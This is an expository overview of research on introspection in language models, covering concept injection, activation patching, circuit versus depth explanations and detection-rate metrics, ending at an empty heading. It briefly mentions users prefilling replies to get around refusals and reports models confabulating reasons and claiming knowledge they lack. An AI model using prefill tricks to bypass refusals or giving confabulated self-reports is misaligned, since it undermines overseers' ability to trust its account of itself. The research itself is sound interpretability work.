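# Self-monitoring in language models: dedicated circuits, representational depth and the evidence from scale

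## How a language model can read its own earlier computation

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such networks. As the network processes text, it produces many intermediate numbers, called activations, which the user never sees. Self-monitoring is any process by which a model represents and uses facts about this internal state. An introspective report is a statement the model makes about its internal state that was caused by that state. "Introspective" here refers only to this causal link and implies nothing about whether the model has experiences.

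Researchers look for such reports by planting a concept in a model's activations and asking the model whether it notices anything. It is still unclear what would produce a correct answer. Some components may specialise in self-report, or several narrow circuits borrowed from other tasks may each handle one kind of question. A network may also need only enough depth to compute on what its earlier layers produced. All three explanations require one part of a network to have access to what another part computed, which is possible only in certain directions.

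### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each token a position. It looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token, then passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, whose 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers make it fairly small by current standards.

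The vector that travels up the stack at one position is that position's residual stream. Layers do not replace it. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The MLP, or feed-forward part of the layer, runs second, so its input includes what the attention part added. This way of describing transformers goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Since every step is an addition, the stream after layer 20 equals the token's starting vector plus everything the first 20 layers added at that position. Some contributions may not stay readable, because later layers can add vectors that cancel earlier ones, and all of them share the same 4,096 numbers.

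After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the model samples its next token from those.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the MLP's formula, which without its indices is

MLP(h) = g(hA)B

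where A and B are learned matrices and g is a simple non-linear function. Each column of A works as a pattern detector. When the stream matches the pattern, the corresponding neuron activates and adds its own row of B to the stream. The MLP does this at each position separately and has no access to any other.

### What an attention head does

Attention heads are the components that carry information between positions, and each layer has multiple heads that run in parallel. A head works in two steps, which use different matrices.

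The first step settles where the head attends. At its own position i, the head multiplies the stream by a matrix Q to get a query. At every position j up to and including i, it multiplies the stream by a matrix K to get a key. Query and key together give a score:

s(i, j) = (hᵢQ) · (hⱼK) / √m

with m the length of the query vector. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

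a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σₖ exp s(i, k), summing over k ≤ i

If a head at the third token gives the three positions scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79 for the first token and 0.11 for each of the others. Most of what the head picks up therefore comes from the first token.

The second step settles what it picks up. A matrix V extracts a value from the stream at each position, and an output matrix O converts the weighted mix of values back to the full width of the stream:

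head output at i = Σⱼ a(i, j) hⱼVO, summing over j ≤ i

Q and K always act as a pair, and so do V and O, so researchers refer to a head's QK and OV computations. These can fail independently. A head may attend to the right token but copy nothing useful from it, or it may copy the right kind of information from the wrong token.

### No special organ needed

In these formulas, h is the token's starting vector only at layer 1. At layer 2 it also contains layer 1's output, and by layer 30 it contains the output of 29 layers. Every head and neuron above the first layer therefore computes a function of the model's own internal state. For example, a neuron that activates when the stream points in a "bread" direction detects an internal state, and it has the same structure as any other neuron.

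So every transformer constantly reads its own earlier computation in a weak sense, but little follows from that. It is harder for a model to represent the fact that it is carrying "bread", and perhaps that "bread" doesn't belong there, and then to say so. The architecture allows this, but whether training produces it is an empirical question.

The same goes for states at earlier tokens. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values it has already computed in the key/value cache, and heads at each new token read from that cache. A model writing its hundredth token can therefore use stored results of its computation on the first ninety-nine, as well as their text. The LessWrong post *latent introspection and other open source introspection* mentions misconceptions on this point. The cache holds what K and V extracted from the residual stream at each layer, not the full stream,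 so a head can retrieve only what its own matrices kept.

### Upward and rightward only

Within a forward pass (one run up through the layers), only layers above 40 can read what layer 40 writes to the stream, and only at the same token or later ones. A head in layer 41 can therefore read the output of layer 40 and the layers below it. A head in layer 12 cannot read layer 40's output even from an earlier token, where the model has already computed it, because at every position layer 12 works on the stream as it was before layer 40 wrote to it.

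Take a toy model with four layers reading three tokens, "River bank flooded". At "bank", a head in layer 1 attends to "River", and layer 2 then writes something like "riverside, not financial" into the stream. These are the places that can read it:

| | River | bank | flooded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Layer 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Layer 2 | no | (writes it) | no |
| Layer 1 | no | no | no |

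Four of the twelve cells can read what layer 2 writes at "bank". None of them are at "River", because attention heads can't read from later words. What layer 1 writes at "River" can reach nine cells. It has six routes to layer 4 at "flooded", depending on which layers carry it to the right and whether it passes through "bank", so it will often arrive altered. What layer 4 writes at "River" reaches no other cell. It feeds only the logits for the next word, which go unused because the text already supplies "bank".

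Layers 1 and 2 at "flooded" can attend to "River" and "bank" and start working out the meaning again from the words. This is recomputation, but from the outside it can look just like reading a stored state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, raises this problem for a model that has to judge whether it meant to say a particular word. The model could use its earlier prediction, work out from the text alone what it would have said, or do something in between.

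The only remaining path from the top layer back to the lowest is the sampled token. If the toy model samples "again" as its fourth token, that word enters at the bottom of the stack, where layer 1 can read it. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) point out in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* that one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. By comparison, a stream of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. Written-out reasoning carries more information because it uses many tokens, but then the model is reading its own text, as any other reader could.

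This restriction causes errors in practice. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe a conversation in which a man takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave advice on footwear for a river bank, and one turn later answered that the bank very likely had a cash machine. They explain this with earlier work on another model, Gemma 2 9B, where the river reading of "bank" emerged only deep in the network, so shallow layers at later tokens could not use it. Newer models make this mistake much less often, though their layers are connected in the same way. Tirosh and colleagues cite a more direct test, on questions that need two facts in sequence. Some models retrieved the first fact too deep in the network for the remaining layers to look up the second. Feeding the late state back into an earlier layer corrected up to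 66% of those failures.

Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, tested transformers on tasks that require constantly updating a state. In one task, the models had to predict where an agent ends up on a small grid after 100 random moves and turns. A standard transformer reached 68% accuracy. A modified one, in which every layer could read a blend of all layers at earlier tokens, reached 100%. A second task required tracking three variables through a 100-statement program. Doubling the standard transformer from four layers to eight raised accuracy on this task only from 33.7% to 47.4%.

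These models were tiny, so their results do not establish how a frontier model behaves. Mozer and colleagues also cite proofs that about log n layers are enough for some tracking problems of n steps, so each update does not always need another layer. Depth still limits self-report, because a model has to find a state, assess it and put it into words using only the layers that remain above it. Standard transformers have no path from deep layers back to shallow ones. Designs that add one, such as the one in *Turbo Connection* (2026), would loosen this limit.

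### Concept vectors and injection

Concept injection gives a model an internal state that the text does not explain, which helps researchers test whether the model reads its states or recomputes them from the text.

The recipe in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* is short. Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 other words, took the average and subtracted it. The average removes whatever all such requests have in common. What remains is the concept vector v for "bread". Injection adds a multiple of it to the residual stream at a chosen layer, at one or more positions, while the input text stays exactly as it was:

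h becomes h + αv

Suppose activations had three dimensions instead of several thousand, the activation for "bread" were (3, 3, 4), and the average over other words were (2, 1, 2). Subtracting the average gives v = (1, 2, 2). If the residual stream at some token is h = (4, 0, −3) and the strength α is 2, injection adds 2v and turns h into (6, 4, 1). Every layer above then works on (6, 4, 1), although nothing in the prompt caused the change.

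Strengths from different papers are not directly comparable. Lindsey multiplied the raw vector by values such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) first scaled v to length 1 and then multiplied it by the length of h, so α is the size of the push relative to h. In the toy case, h has length 5 and v has length 3, so a strength of 2 means a push of length 6 on Lindsey's scale and 10 on theirs.

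An injected vector, like any other state, can affect only higher layers, at its own position and later ones. If the injection continues while the model answers, the vector also directly influences the words of the answer. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Latent Introspection* by injecting only into the earlier part of the conversation. The vector is no longer in the current stream when the model answers, so any trace of it has to come through the cached keys and values or through text the model wrote in the meantime.

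Lindsey himself raises two concerns about this evidence. Models do not encounter injected vectors in training, and a vector labelled "bread" may also represent other things in the network.

### Testing what a component does

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read some property off a model's activations, such as whether an injection took place. An accurate probe shows that the information is present but, as Ferrando and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the model's output.

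*Ablation* means replacing a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and observing how the model's behaviour changes. The results can be misleading because zeros can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Other components also sometimes compensate for the missing one, so a head may contribute to a behaviour even if removing it changes nothing.

*Activation patching* is less disruptive. The researcher runs the model twice, for example with and without an injection, and copies one component's activation from the first run into the second. If the answer changes, that component carries information that affects the answer. The researcher can also copy from the clean run into the injected one to see whether the report disappears. Zou and colleagues patched in both directions to identify the attention heads they call gate heads and router heads.

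A *base model* has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A *post-trained model* is the same network after further training has turned it into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests. Lindsey's experiments include pairs of Claude models that share a base model but went through different post-training. The models in each pair have the same layers and connections between them, so any difference in their reports must come from how post-training changed their weights.

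## What a dedicated circuit would be, and what dependence on depth would be

Activation patching can show that a group of heads or neurons affects what a model reports about itself, but not whether the group is specialized for self-report or does a more general job that self-report also requires. Telling these apart takes definitions strict enough to exclude some groups.

### Three hypotheses

A circuit is a set of components that researchers have shown, by intervening on them, to play a joint causal role in a behaviour. According to the *dedicated-module hypothesis*, one circuit serves self-report in general and little else. The same attention heads and neurons would then matter when a model reports an injected concept, judges whether it meant to write a word, or states how sure it is of an answer.

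Under the *narrow-circuits hypothesis*, several separate circuits each support one kind of self-report, and many of them are reused from other tasks. For example, a circuit that checks whether two things are consistent might be used mostly for arithmetic and factual claims, and for self-report only when someone asks the model about its own output.

The *depth hypothesis* does without specialised components. Accurate self-report follows from having enough layers and rich enough representations.

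These hypotheses overlap. Self-report can need many layers and still be produced by a small circuit. For example, the gate heads that Zou and colleagues found in the small model Qwen3-4B are in layers 17 to 23, after many layers of computation. Only the claim that no components are specialised conflicts with the other two hypotheses, and finding a circuit is not enough to refute it. Everything a transformer does passes through some components, so a researcher who looks for the ones that matter will find some. Evidence against the depth hypothesis would be components that matter for self-report and for little else.

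### Three marks of a dedicated module

A dedicated module should have *specificity*, meaning that removing it has little effect on other tasks, and *generality*, meaning that removing it damages reports about many kinds of internal state. It should also have *dissociability*, meaning that a model can lose the module alone and still have the internal states and act on them. If the concept "bread" were injected into a model without its module, the model would still drift towards the topic of bread but would deny noticing anything. Intact models sometimes behave this way. In one failure that Lindsey describes, the concept "ocean" was injected into Claude Opus 4.1, which denied detecting any injected thought and then immediately remarked that the ocean was calm.

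The numbers in this table are invented, to show what the marks would look like in data.

| Task | Intact model | Module removed | Borrowed circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports an injected concept | 60% | 12% | 58% |
| Says whether it meant to write a word | 75% | 22% | 30% |
| Says whether it knows a name | 80% | 35% | 79% |
| Drifts towards an injected topic | 90% | 89% | 90% |
| Checks sums | 95% | 94% | 61% |

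Removing the module ruins all three kinds of report and nothing else, while removing the borrowed circuit, here a consistency checker, ruins one kind of report and also ruins the sums.

Dissociability is the best grounded in the literature of the three. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model introspects in the strong sense only if it has both privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that the model's report depends on its internal states in a way the input alone could not supply. Second-order computation means that the model represents something *about* its other representations. Privileged access is not enough, because a model that labels a film review as negative also reads the label off its hidden states, and this is not usually called introspection. They treat dissociability as the practical sign of second-order computation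 but not as part of its definition, since some theories of introspection don't require it.

They also describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of the activation vector passes a threshold. This rule could be very accurate without monitoring anything in an interesting sense. It would also do well on two of the three marks. Deleting it would harm no other task. It fails only on generality, because it can answer only one question. So the test for a dedicated circuit depends heavily on generality, which experiments that find a circuit in a single task can't establish.

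Specificity is also an imperfect criterion. Because a good self-monitor would be useful, training might well make other abilities depend on it, such as declining questions the model can't answer. Removing the monitor would then impair those abilities too. Specificity is therefore a matter of degree, and a circuit that falls slightly short of it can still count as a module.

### Four things called depth

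Depth most simply means the number of layers, L. For reporting a state, the number that matters is how many layers remain after the state forms, which is L − ℓ if it forms at layer ℓ. In a 40-layer model, a state that forms at layer 27 leaves 13 layers. In a 60-layer model, the state might still form at layer 27, leaving 33, or at about the same relative depth, layer 40, leaving 20. The larger model might also use all its extra layers to build a better state, which would then form at layer 47 and leave 13, as before.

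Depth can also mean abstractness, or how far a representation has moved from particular words towards their meaning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic study, traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku that work the same way whatever the language of the prompt. These were more prominent in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model, but that comparison can't separate the effect of extra layers from that of extra width or better training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic paper, describes a set of representations that a model can put into words. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, summarising the finding in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), say that this set occupies a band of intermediate layers, so not everything useful for a report is in the top layers.

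Finally, people say "deeper" when they mean bigger. In a standard transformer with L layers and a residual stream of d numbers, the layers contain about

12 × L × d²

parameters. With 32 layers and d = 4,096 that comes to 6.4 billion. Doubling d to 8,192 gives 25.8 billion, four times as many, without adding a single layer. If the wider model turned out to report its states more accurately, the layer count could not be the reason.

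### The argument for depth

The argument is that a model can compute a report about a state only after the state exists, which within one forward pass means in higher layers. Larger models have more layers in which to compute the report, so they should report more accurately.

The claim that the report must come after the state holds, but partly by definition, since an introspective report as defined here must be caused by the state. A model can also answer correctly without reading the state, because whatever produced the state may also have produced the answer. For example, a familiar name could trigger both the retrieval of facts and the words "yes, I know that one", without either having to come first. Such an answer is not an introspective report, and a good share of what looks like self-report may be of this kind.

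A model runs all its layers again for each new token, so when it writes text, self-monitoring need not be limited to the higher layers. There are signs that this matters. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that open-source models needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to guess the right concept, and that wrong guesses came earlier than right ones. The extra tokens may have supplied extra computation, or they may have given the injected concept more chances to leak into the text, where the model could read it. Zou and colleagues avoided this leakage by scoring only the first token of the answer.

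Larger models usually have more layers, but as the arithmetic above shows, the extra layers may not be where a report needs them.

The argument's weakest point is a rarely stated assumption that a network with spare layers will use them for self-report. Lindsey tested base models as well as assistants, and none of the base models correctly named injected concepts more often than it raised false alarms. Post-training adds no layers, so unless the base models had an ability that the prompt failed to draw out, having many layers is not sufficient for self-report. It may still be necessary, but that is a weaker claim, which proponents of dedicated circuits can accept.

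### The argument for circuits

The case for circuits starts with evidence that a few components control a model's self-reports. In three models, Zou and colleagues could raise or suppress reports of an injection by patching 32 attention heads, about 3 to 4% of the total. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection to MLPs about 70% of the way up the network, which are necessary and sufficient for it. For these components to count as a dedicated module, they would also have to serve other kinds of self-report and do little else.

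Showing that a set of heads controls a model's answer is little evidence that those heads are dedicated to self-monitoring. Any yes-or-no answer has to pass through components that push the output towards yes or no, and those components would look decisive in a patching experiment whatever the question was. Zou and colleagues compared their heads with random sets of the same size from the same layers and found that the random sets had smaller effects. The chosen heads therefore matter more for this task than others in the same layers, but the comparison doesn't show what they do in other tasks.

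A share of 3 or 4% is also not unusually small. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". To stop the model from copying "Sally", they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of its heads. The models and methods differ, but repeating a name is a very ordinary task for a language model, and it also depends on a small minority of heads. The researchers suspect they needed so many because later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending. When they froze the other heads' attention, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough.

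Whether the same components serve other self-reports is almost entirely open. Zou and colleagues leave free-form reports and other kinds of internal change to future work. The existing evidence suggests that different self-reports use different components. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, detecting an injected concept and naming it depend on distinct mechanisms in different layers. These could still be two stages of one module, as hearing a noise and recognising it are, but both stages would have to depend on some shared component, and none has been found so far.

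A dedicated circuit would do little besides self-monitoring. Kamath and colleagues label heads by their role in one prompt and warn that they don't generally expect a head to have only that role. The same caution applies to any head named after a single self-report task.

### What Lindsey thinks is going on

Lindsey set out to show that introspective reports happen, and he only speculates about how, looking for the simplest mechanisms that would suffice. He allows that a model could maintain a global representation of its own "thoughts" and answer arbitrary questions about it, but he finds no evidence of this in his experiments. His "most prosaic explanation" is that the model has several circuits, each supporting one narrow ability, and that some of them reuse mechanisms that serve another purpose.

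The set of reportable representations that Anthropic later described is the closest thing to the global version. However, a shared store of reportable content is different from a module that reads it, since several narrow circuits could all draw on the same store.

#### Noticing an injected concept

According to Lindsey, a model can name an injected concept more easily than it can report noticing one. Adding a "bread" vector makes the model inclined to talk about bread, so once it has answered "yes, I notice something", it will tend to say "bread". But to answer "yes", it has to compute whether its current state fits the context.

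A single MLP layer could do a crude version of this, with one neuron for each direction to be monitored. In the earlier toy example, the "bread" vector was (1, 2, 2), and injection changed the stream from (4, 0, −3) to (6, 4, 1). The neuron's input is the dot product of the stream with the "bread" vector, which rises from −2 to 16, so a threshold of 10 would detect the injection.

Now suppose the conversation is about baking and the stream is (5, 4, 2). The dot product is 17, so the neuron fires even though nothing was injected. To avoid this, the network has to estimate how much "bread" to expect from the context and subtract it. If the expected value is 16 in the baking conversation and −2 in the other one, the differences are 1 and 18, and the threshold separates the two cases again. This is why Lindsey thinks the real mechanism must be more sophisticated than a row of neurons with fixed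 thresholds. The expected value has to come from elsewhere in the context, presumably through attention.

Any such detector seems more sensitive to some directions than to others. Opus 4.1 detected abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" more often than other words. It detected random vectors only when they were much longer, and even then in only 9 of 100 trials. A detector that simply responded to large activations would not be so selective. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that one direction explains much of the variation in detection, but the computation is spread over several.

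Lederman and Mahowald's results fit an anomaly detector well. Their models could often detect that something had happened but not reliably identify it, and instead named common, concrete words such as "apple". But such a detector could also respond to anomalies other than injections. Singh and colleagues added trials that used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without editing its activations. Four open-weight models frequently classed these trials as injections, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish the two.

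Zou and colleagues count noticing an internally caused change as introspection, provided that the report depends on the change and doesn't merely translate it into words, so they don't treat anomaly detection as a rival to introspection. Much of this dispute is about what "introspection" means. The result of Singh and colleagues counts against a dedicated module, because a detector that responds to strange prompts as readily as to strange activations looks like a general mechanism. Lindsey reaches a similar view by arguing that no model encountered an injected vector in training, so whatever detects one must have developed for something else.

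#### Telling thoughts from text

In a second experiment, Lindsey injected a concept into the tokens of an unrelated sentence. He then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to give the word it was thinking about. Opus 4.1 could often do both, and every Claude model in the comparison did well above chance.

Lindsey's explanation is that the model selects different attention heads for each request. The instruction to repeat the line might bring in heads in early layers, where the residual stream is still close to the text, while the question about thoughts brings in heads from later layers. Or both sets of heads might work in the same layers but read different directions. Neither version requires a dedicated module, because the heads are ordinary and the model has to match instructions to the right heads for nearly every task. Lindsey suggests that this ability grew out of modelling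 characters in text, since predicting what a character will say often depends on what that character is thinking.

#### Deciding whether a word was intended

The third proposal comes from an experiment on *prefilling*, in which a user writes part of the assistant's reply. Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, then prefilled a random word, such as "bread", as its answer. In the next turn he asked whether the model had meant to say that or if it was an accident. Models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

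Next he injected the concept vector for the prefilled word into the tokens of the original sentence, so that "bread" was present in the model's activations before the word appeared. Opus 4.1 then called the word an accident much less often, and it made up reasons for having thought of it. He also injected an unrelated word as a control, to check that the match with the prefilled word mattered. Injecting the matching word only later, during the question about whether the answer was an accident, had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depends on its activations from before the word appeared, and not just on whether the word suits the sentence.

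To explain this, Lindsey turns to the *concordance heads* that Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These heads have QK matrices that give a high attention score when the features at two positions fit together, as "yellow" and "banana" do. When someone asks Haiku whether a banana is yellow, they attend to "banana" and write something like "plausible property" into the residual stream. *Discordance heads* attend when the features clash and write "discordant statement". Kamath and colleagues had expected Haiku to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare, but they found no clear sign of this. When they swapped a "yellow" feature for a "red" one on the query side, the answer changed from yes to no. The same heads also distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

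In the prefill case, the query would come from the word that appeared in the reply, and the key from the model's stored prediction of what it would say next. A good match would indicate that the model had intended the word. Lindsey calls such heads a natural candidate but did not test them. If he is right, a circuit for checking facts and sums also checks the model's own intentions, which is the borrowed circuit in the table above. Training might favor this because knowing whether the last word was likely helps the model predict the next one, and because users often prefill replies to get around a model's refusals.

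The prefill effect was strongest when Lindsey injected slightly over halfway up Opus 4.1. The best layer for noticing injections and for telling thoughts from text was about two thirds of the way up, and injecting there did nothing useful in the prefill experiment. He takes this as a sign that the model uses different mechanisms for these tasks. The case is a little stronger than he puts it, because information flows upward through the layers, so a single mechanism near the top could have read injections at both heights. A prefill checker between the halfway and two-thirds points could read only the lower injection, which fits his result. Other explanations are possible, since concept vectors taken from different layers may not represent the same thing, and the comparison covers a single model.

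### A hard case: knowing what one knows

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how Google's Gemma 2 models judge whether they know about something. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then split the residual stream into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

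Across all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the known-entity feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-entity one. The most general features were in the middle layers. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the 2B chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions. Strengthening the known-entity feature led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Since the features came from the base model, post-training seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism.

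*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku interact when it answers or declines a question about a person. Features for "can't answer" are active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Familiar names activate known-entity features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Haiku therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but apologizes when asked about the made-up Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. The account is incomplete, because activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions that did work had to be very strong.

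There is some reason to think that the model is reading its own state here, rather than just classifying names. Whether a model has facts about a name depends on what it learned, not on the letters in the name, so two models can differ over the same name. The features also influence explicit self-report. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, changing the features shifted its answer slightly.

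The mistakes support the second view. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. The known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough produced a refusal. The model recognised the name but lacked the fact, and the circuit responded to the name. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* similarly reports that Gemma, in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that steering still worked on this wrong belief. A circuit that checked whether retrieval had succeeded ought to do better. Lindsey notes that the circuit appears to run separately from the one that retrieves the facts, and concludes that a model can answer questions about its knowledge without introspecting on its activations.

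I would put the line in the question rather than in the circuit.

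## How the accuracy of introspective reports is measured

When Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises for not knowing who Michael Batkin is, it makes a true statement about itself. Whether it introspected depends on the definition of introspection, and some researchers use stricter definitions than others. Some models will therefore pass a test that checks only whether their statements are true but fail a stricter one.

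### Lindsey's four criteria

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey) sets four conditions for a model's description of its internal state, including accuracy and grounding. *Accuracy* means that the description is true. Models often fail this condition, for instance by claiming knowledge they lack. *Grounding* means that the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. When a model calls itself a transformer, the description is accurate but not grounded, because the model learned it in training and did not inspect its own layers.

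*Internality* excludes any report the model could have inferred from its own earlier words. If a researcher steers a model towards one topic for several sentences, the model can detect that it keeps returning to the topic by rereading those sentences, as any other reader could.

The last condition, *metacognitive representation*, is the hardest to test. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The question leads the model to begin with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes it add "love". The answer is true and the stimulation caused it, but until the model produced the word, nothing in it represented the fact that it was thinking about love. Lindsey requires the model to represent such a fact before or while it writes the report.

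He doesn't demonstrate this directly, but he asks whether the model notices anything unexpected, and a tendency to say "bread" isn't enough by itself for the model to answer that question.

### Access that outsiders lack

The main rival definition began as an objection to a more permissive one. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comşa and Shanahan count a model as introspecting if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply with a counterexample in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake. The person correctly concludes that they have a fever, and the fever caused the conclusion, but this isn't introspection because anyone who saw the thermometer could have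 concluded the same thing.

Song and colleagues require *privileged self-access*. A process counts as introspection only if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They reason that there is no point in asking the model if an outside evaluator can get the same information with no more computation.

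Song and colleagues tested whether models can report their own sampling temperature, a number by which the software divides the logits before it picks a word. High temperatures make unlikely words more common. Comşa and Shanahan had asked models to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated this with four GPT and Gemini models, but asked for factual or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence, and all of them were close to chance.

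The network never receives the temperature as an input, but a model could still estimate it by comparing the words in its output with its own stored predictions, much as Opus 4.1 seems to do when it judges whether it meant to write a word. An outside reader lacks those predictions, so a model that used them would have had privileged access. There was no sign that any of the four models did.

The definition leaves open who the third party is. An engineer who can read the activations and knows which vector to look for can detect an injection with one dot product, which takes far less compute than running a language model, but someone who has only the transcript can't detect it at all. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) settles this by defining access as privileged if someone who knows only the input and output texts cannot reliably recover the quantity. Concept injection fits this definition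 well, because the prompt is the same whether or not the researcher injects anything.

### The thought-injection experiment

In Lindsey's prompt, a researcher claims to be able to inject "thoughts" into the model's network and promises to do so on half of the trials. The model's reply is "Ok". The researcher then announces a trial and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. Lindsey added a concept vector on injection trials, from the line break before the words "Trial 1" until the end of the model's answer, and added nothing on control trials.

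The experiment used 50 randomly selected words as the injected concepts, among them "bread", "secrecy" and "volcanoes", and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. To pass, an answer had to be coherent, say that the model noticed an injected thought, and name the right concept. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, because a model that has already written the word could infer the injection from its own output. In one failed trial, the model denied noticing anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its normal state, remarked that this was odd, and only then reported an injected thought.

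At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of trials, or about ten of 50 words, with a standard error of nearly six percentage points. Because this is the highest score from a sweep over layers and strengths, noise probably inflates it slightly. In 100 trials without an injection, Opus 4.1 never claimed to detect one. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, but even then lucky guesses would explain few of the successes, since they would also have had to name the right word.

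Injection might simply make the model more agreeable or less sure of its answers. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and the model did not say yes more often.

Other vectors also triggered reports, but less reliably. Opus 4.1 detected random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, but these were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, rather than the usual 2. Concept vectors with their signs reversed worked about as well as ordinary ones at strength 4, although the words the model named followed no pattern. Those words can't be scored because nobody knows what the reverse of "bread" means. But the model evidently doesn't need a recognisable concept to report that something is there.

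The results depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%. Only 2 of the 50 answers on injection trials suggested any awareness of the concept.

### Detection rates and false alarms

A model that always says yes will detect every injection, so researchers need the rate of reports both with and without one:

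detection rate = P(model reports an injection | injection)

false positive rate = P(model reports an injection | no injection)

net detection = detection rate − false positive rate

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives figures for two versions of Google's Gemma 3 27B that show why the subtraction matters.

| Gemma 3 27B | Detection rate | False positive rate | Net detection |
|---|---|---|---|
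| Base model | 39.5 to 41.7% | 42.3% | −2.8 to −0.6 points |
| Post-trained model | 10.8% | 0% | 10.8 points |

The base model's detection rate is almost four times the post-trained model's, but that model says yes about equally often with or without an injection, so its answers carry no information about whether one occurred. The post-trained model misses nine injections out of ten, but when it reports one, it is right. Its detection rate is for strength 2, while the base model's range covers strengths up to 4.

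Two further rates measure whether the model can name the injected concept. The *introspection rate* is the share of injection trials on which the model both reports an injection and names the right concept. *Forced identification* starts the model's reply with the claim that it has detected a thought, then checks whether the model completes the sentence correctly. This measures the model's ability to name a concept separately from its tendency to report one.

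Papers report different rates as their main result. Lindsey's 20% counts only trials in which the model correctly names the injected concept, so it should be compared with the post-trained Gemma's introspection rate of 4.6%, not the 10.8% above. Lederman and Mahowald exclude garbled and off-topic answers from the total before they calculate detection rates, while Lindsey counts them as failures. A model that often gives such answers under strong injections will therefore score higher by their method than by his.

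Net detection also depends on how readily a model reports an injection. Suppose a model computes an internal signal that varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, and that injection raises its average from 0 to 1. If the model reports an injection whenever the signal passes 0.5, it will do so on 69% of injection trials and 31% of control trials, a difference of 38 points. If the threshold is 2, the rates are 16% and 2%, and the difference shrinks to 14 points. The signal is equally informative in both cases, so a low score may reflect a high threshold for reporting, poor detection or both. Researchers on human self-knowledge use signal detection theory to estimate sensitivity and the threshold separately. This is difficult for a model that never gives false positives, because the estimate needs a false positive rate above zero.

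### When injection pushes a model towards "yes"

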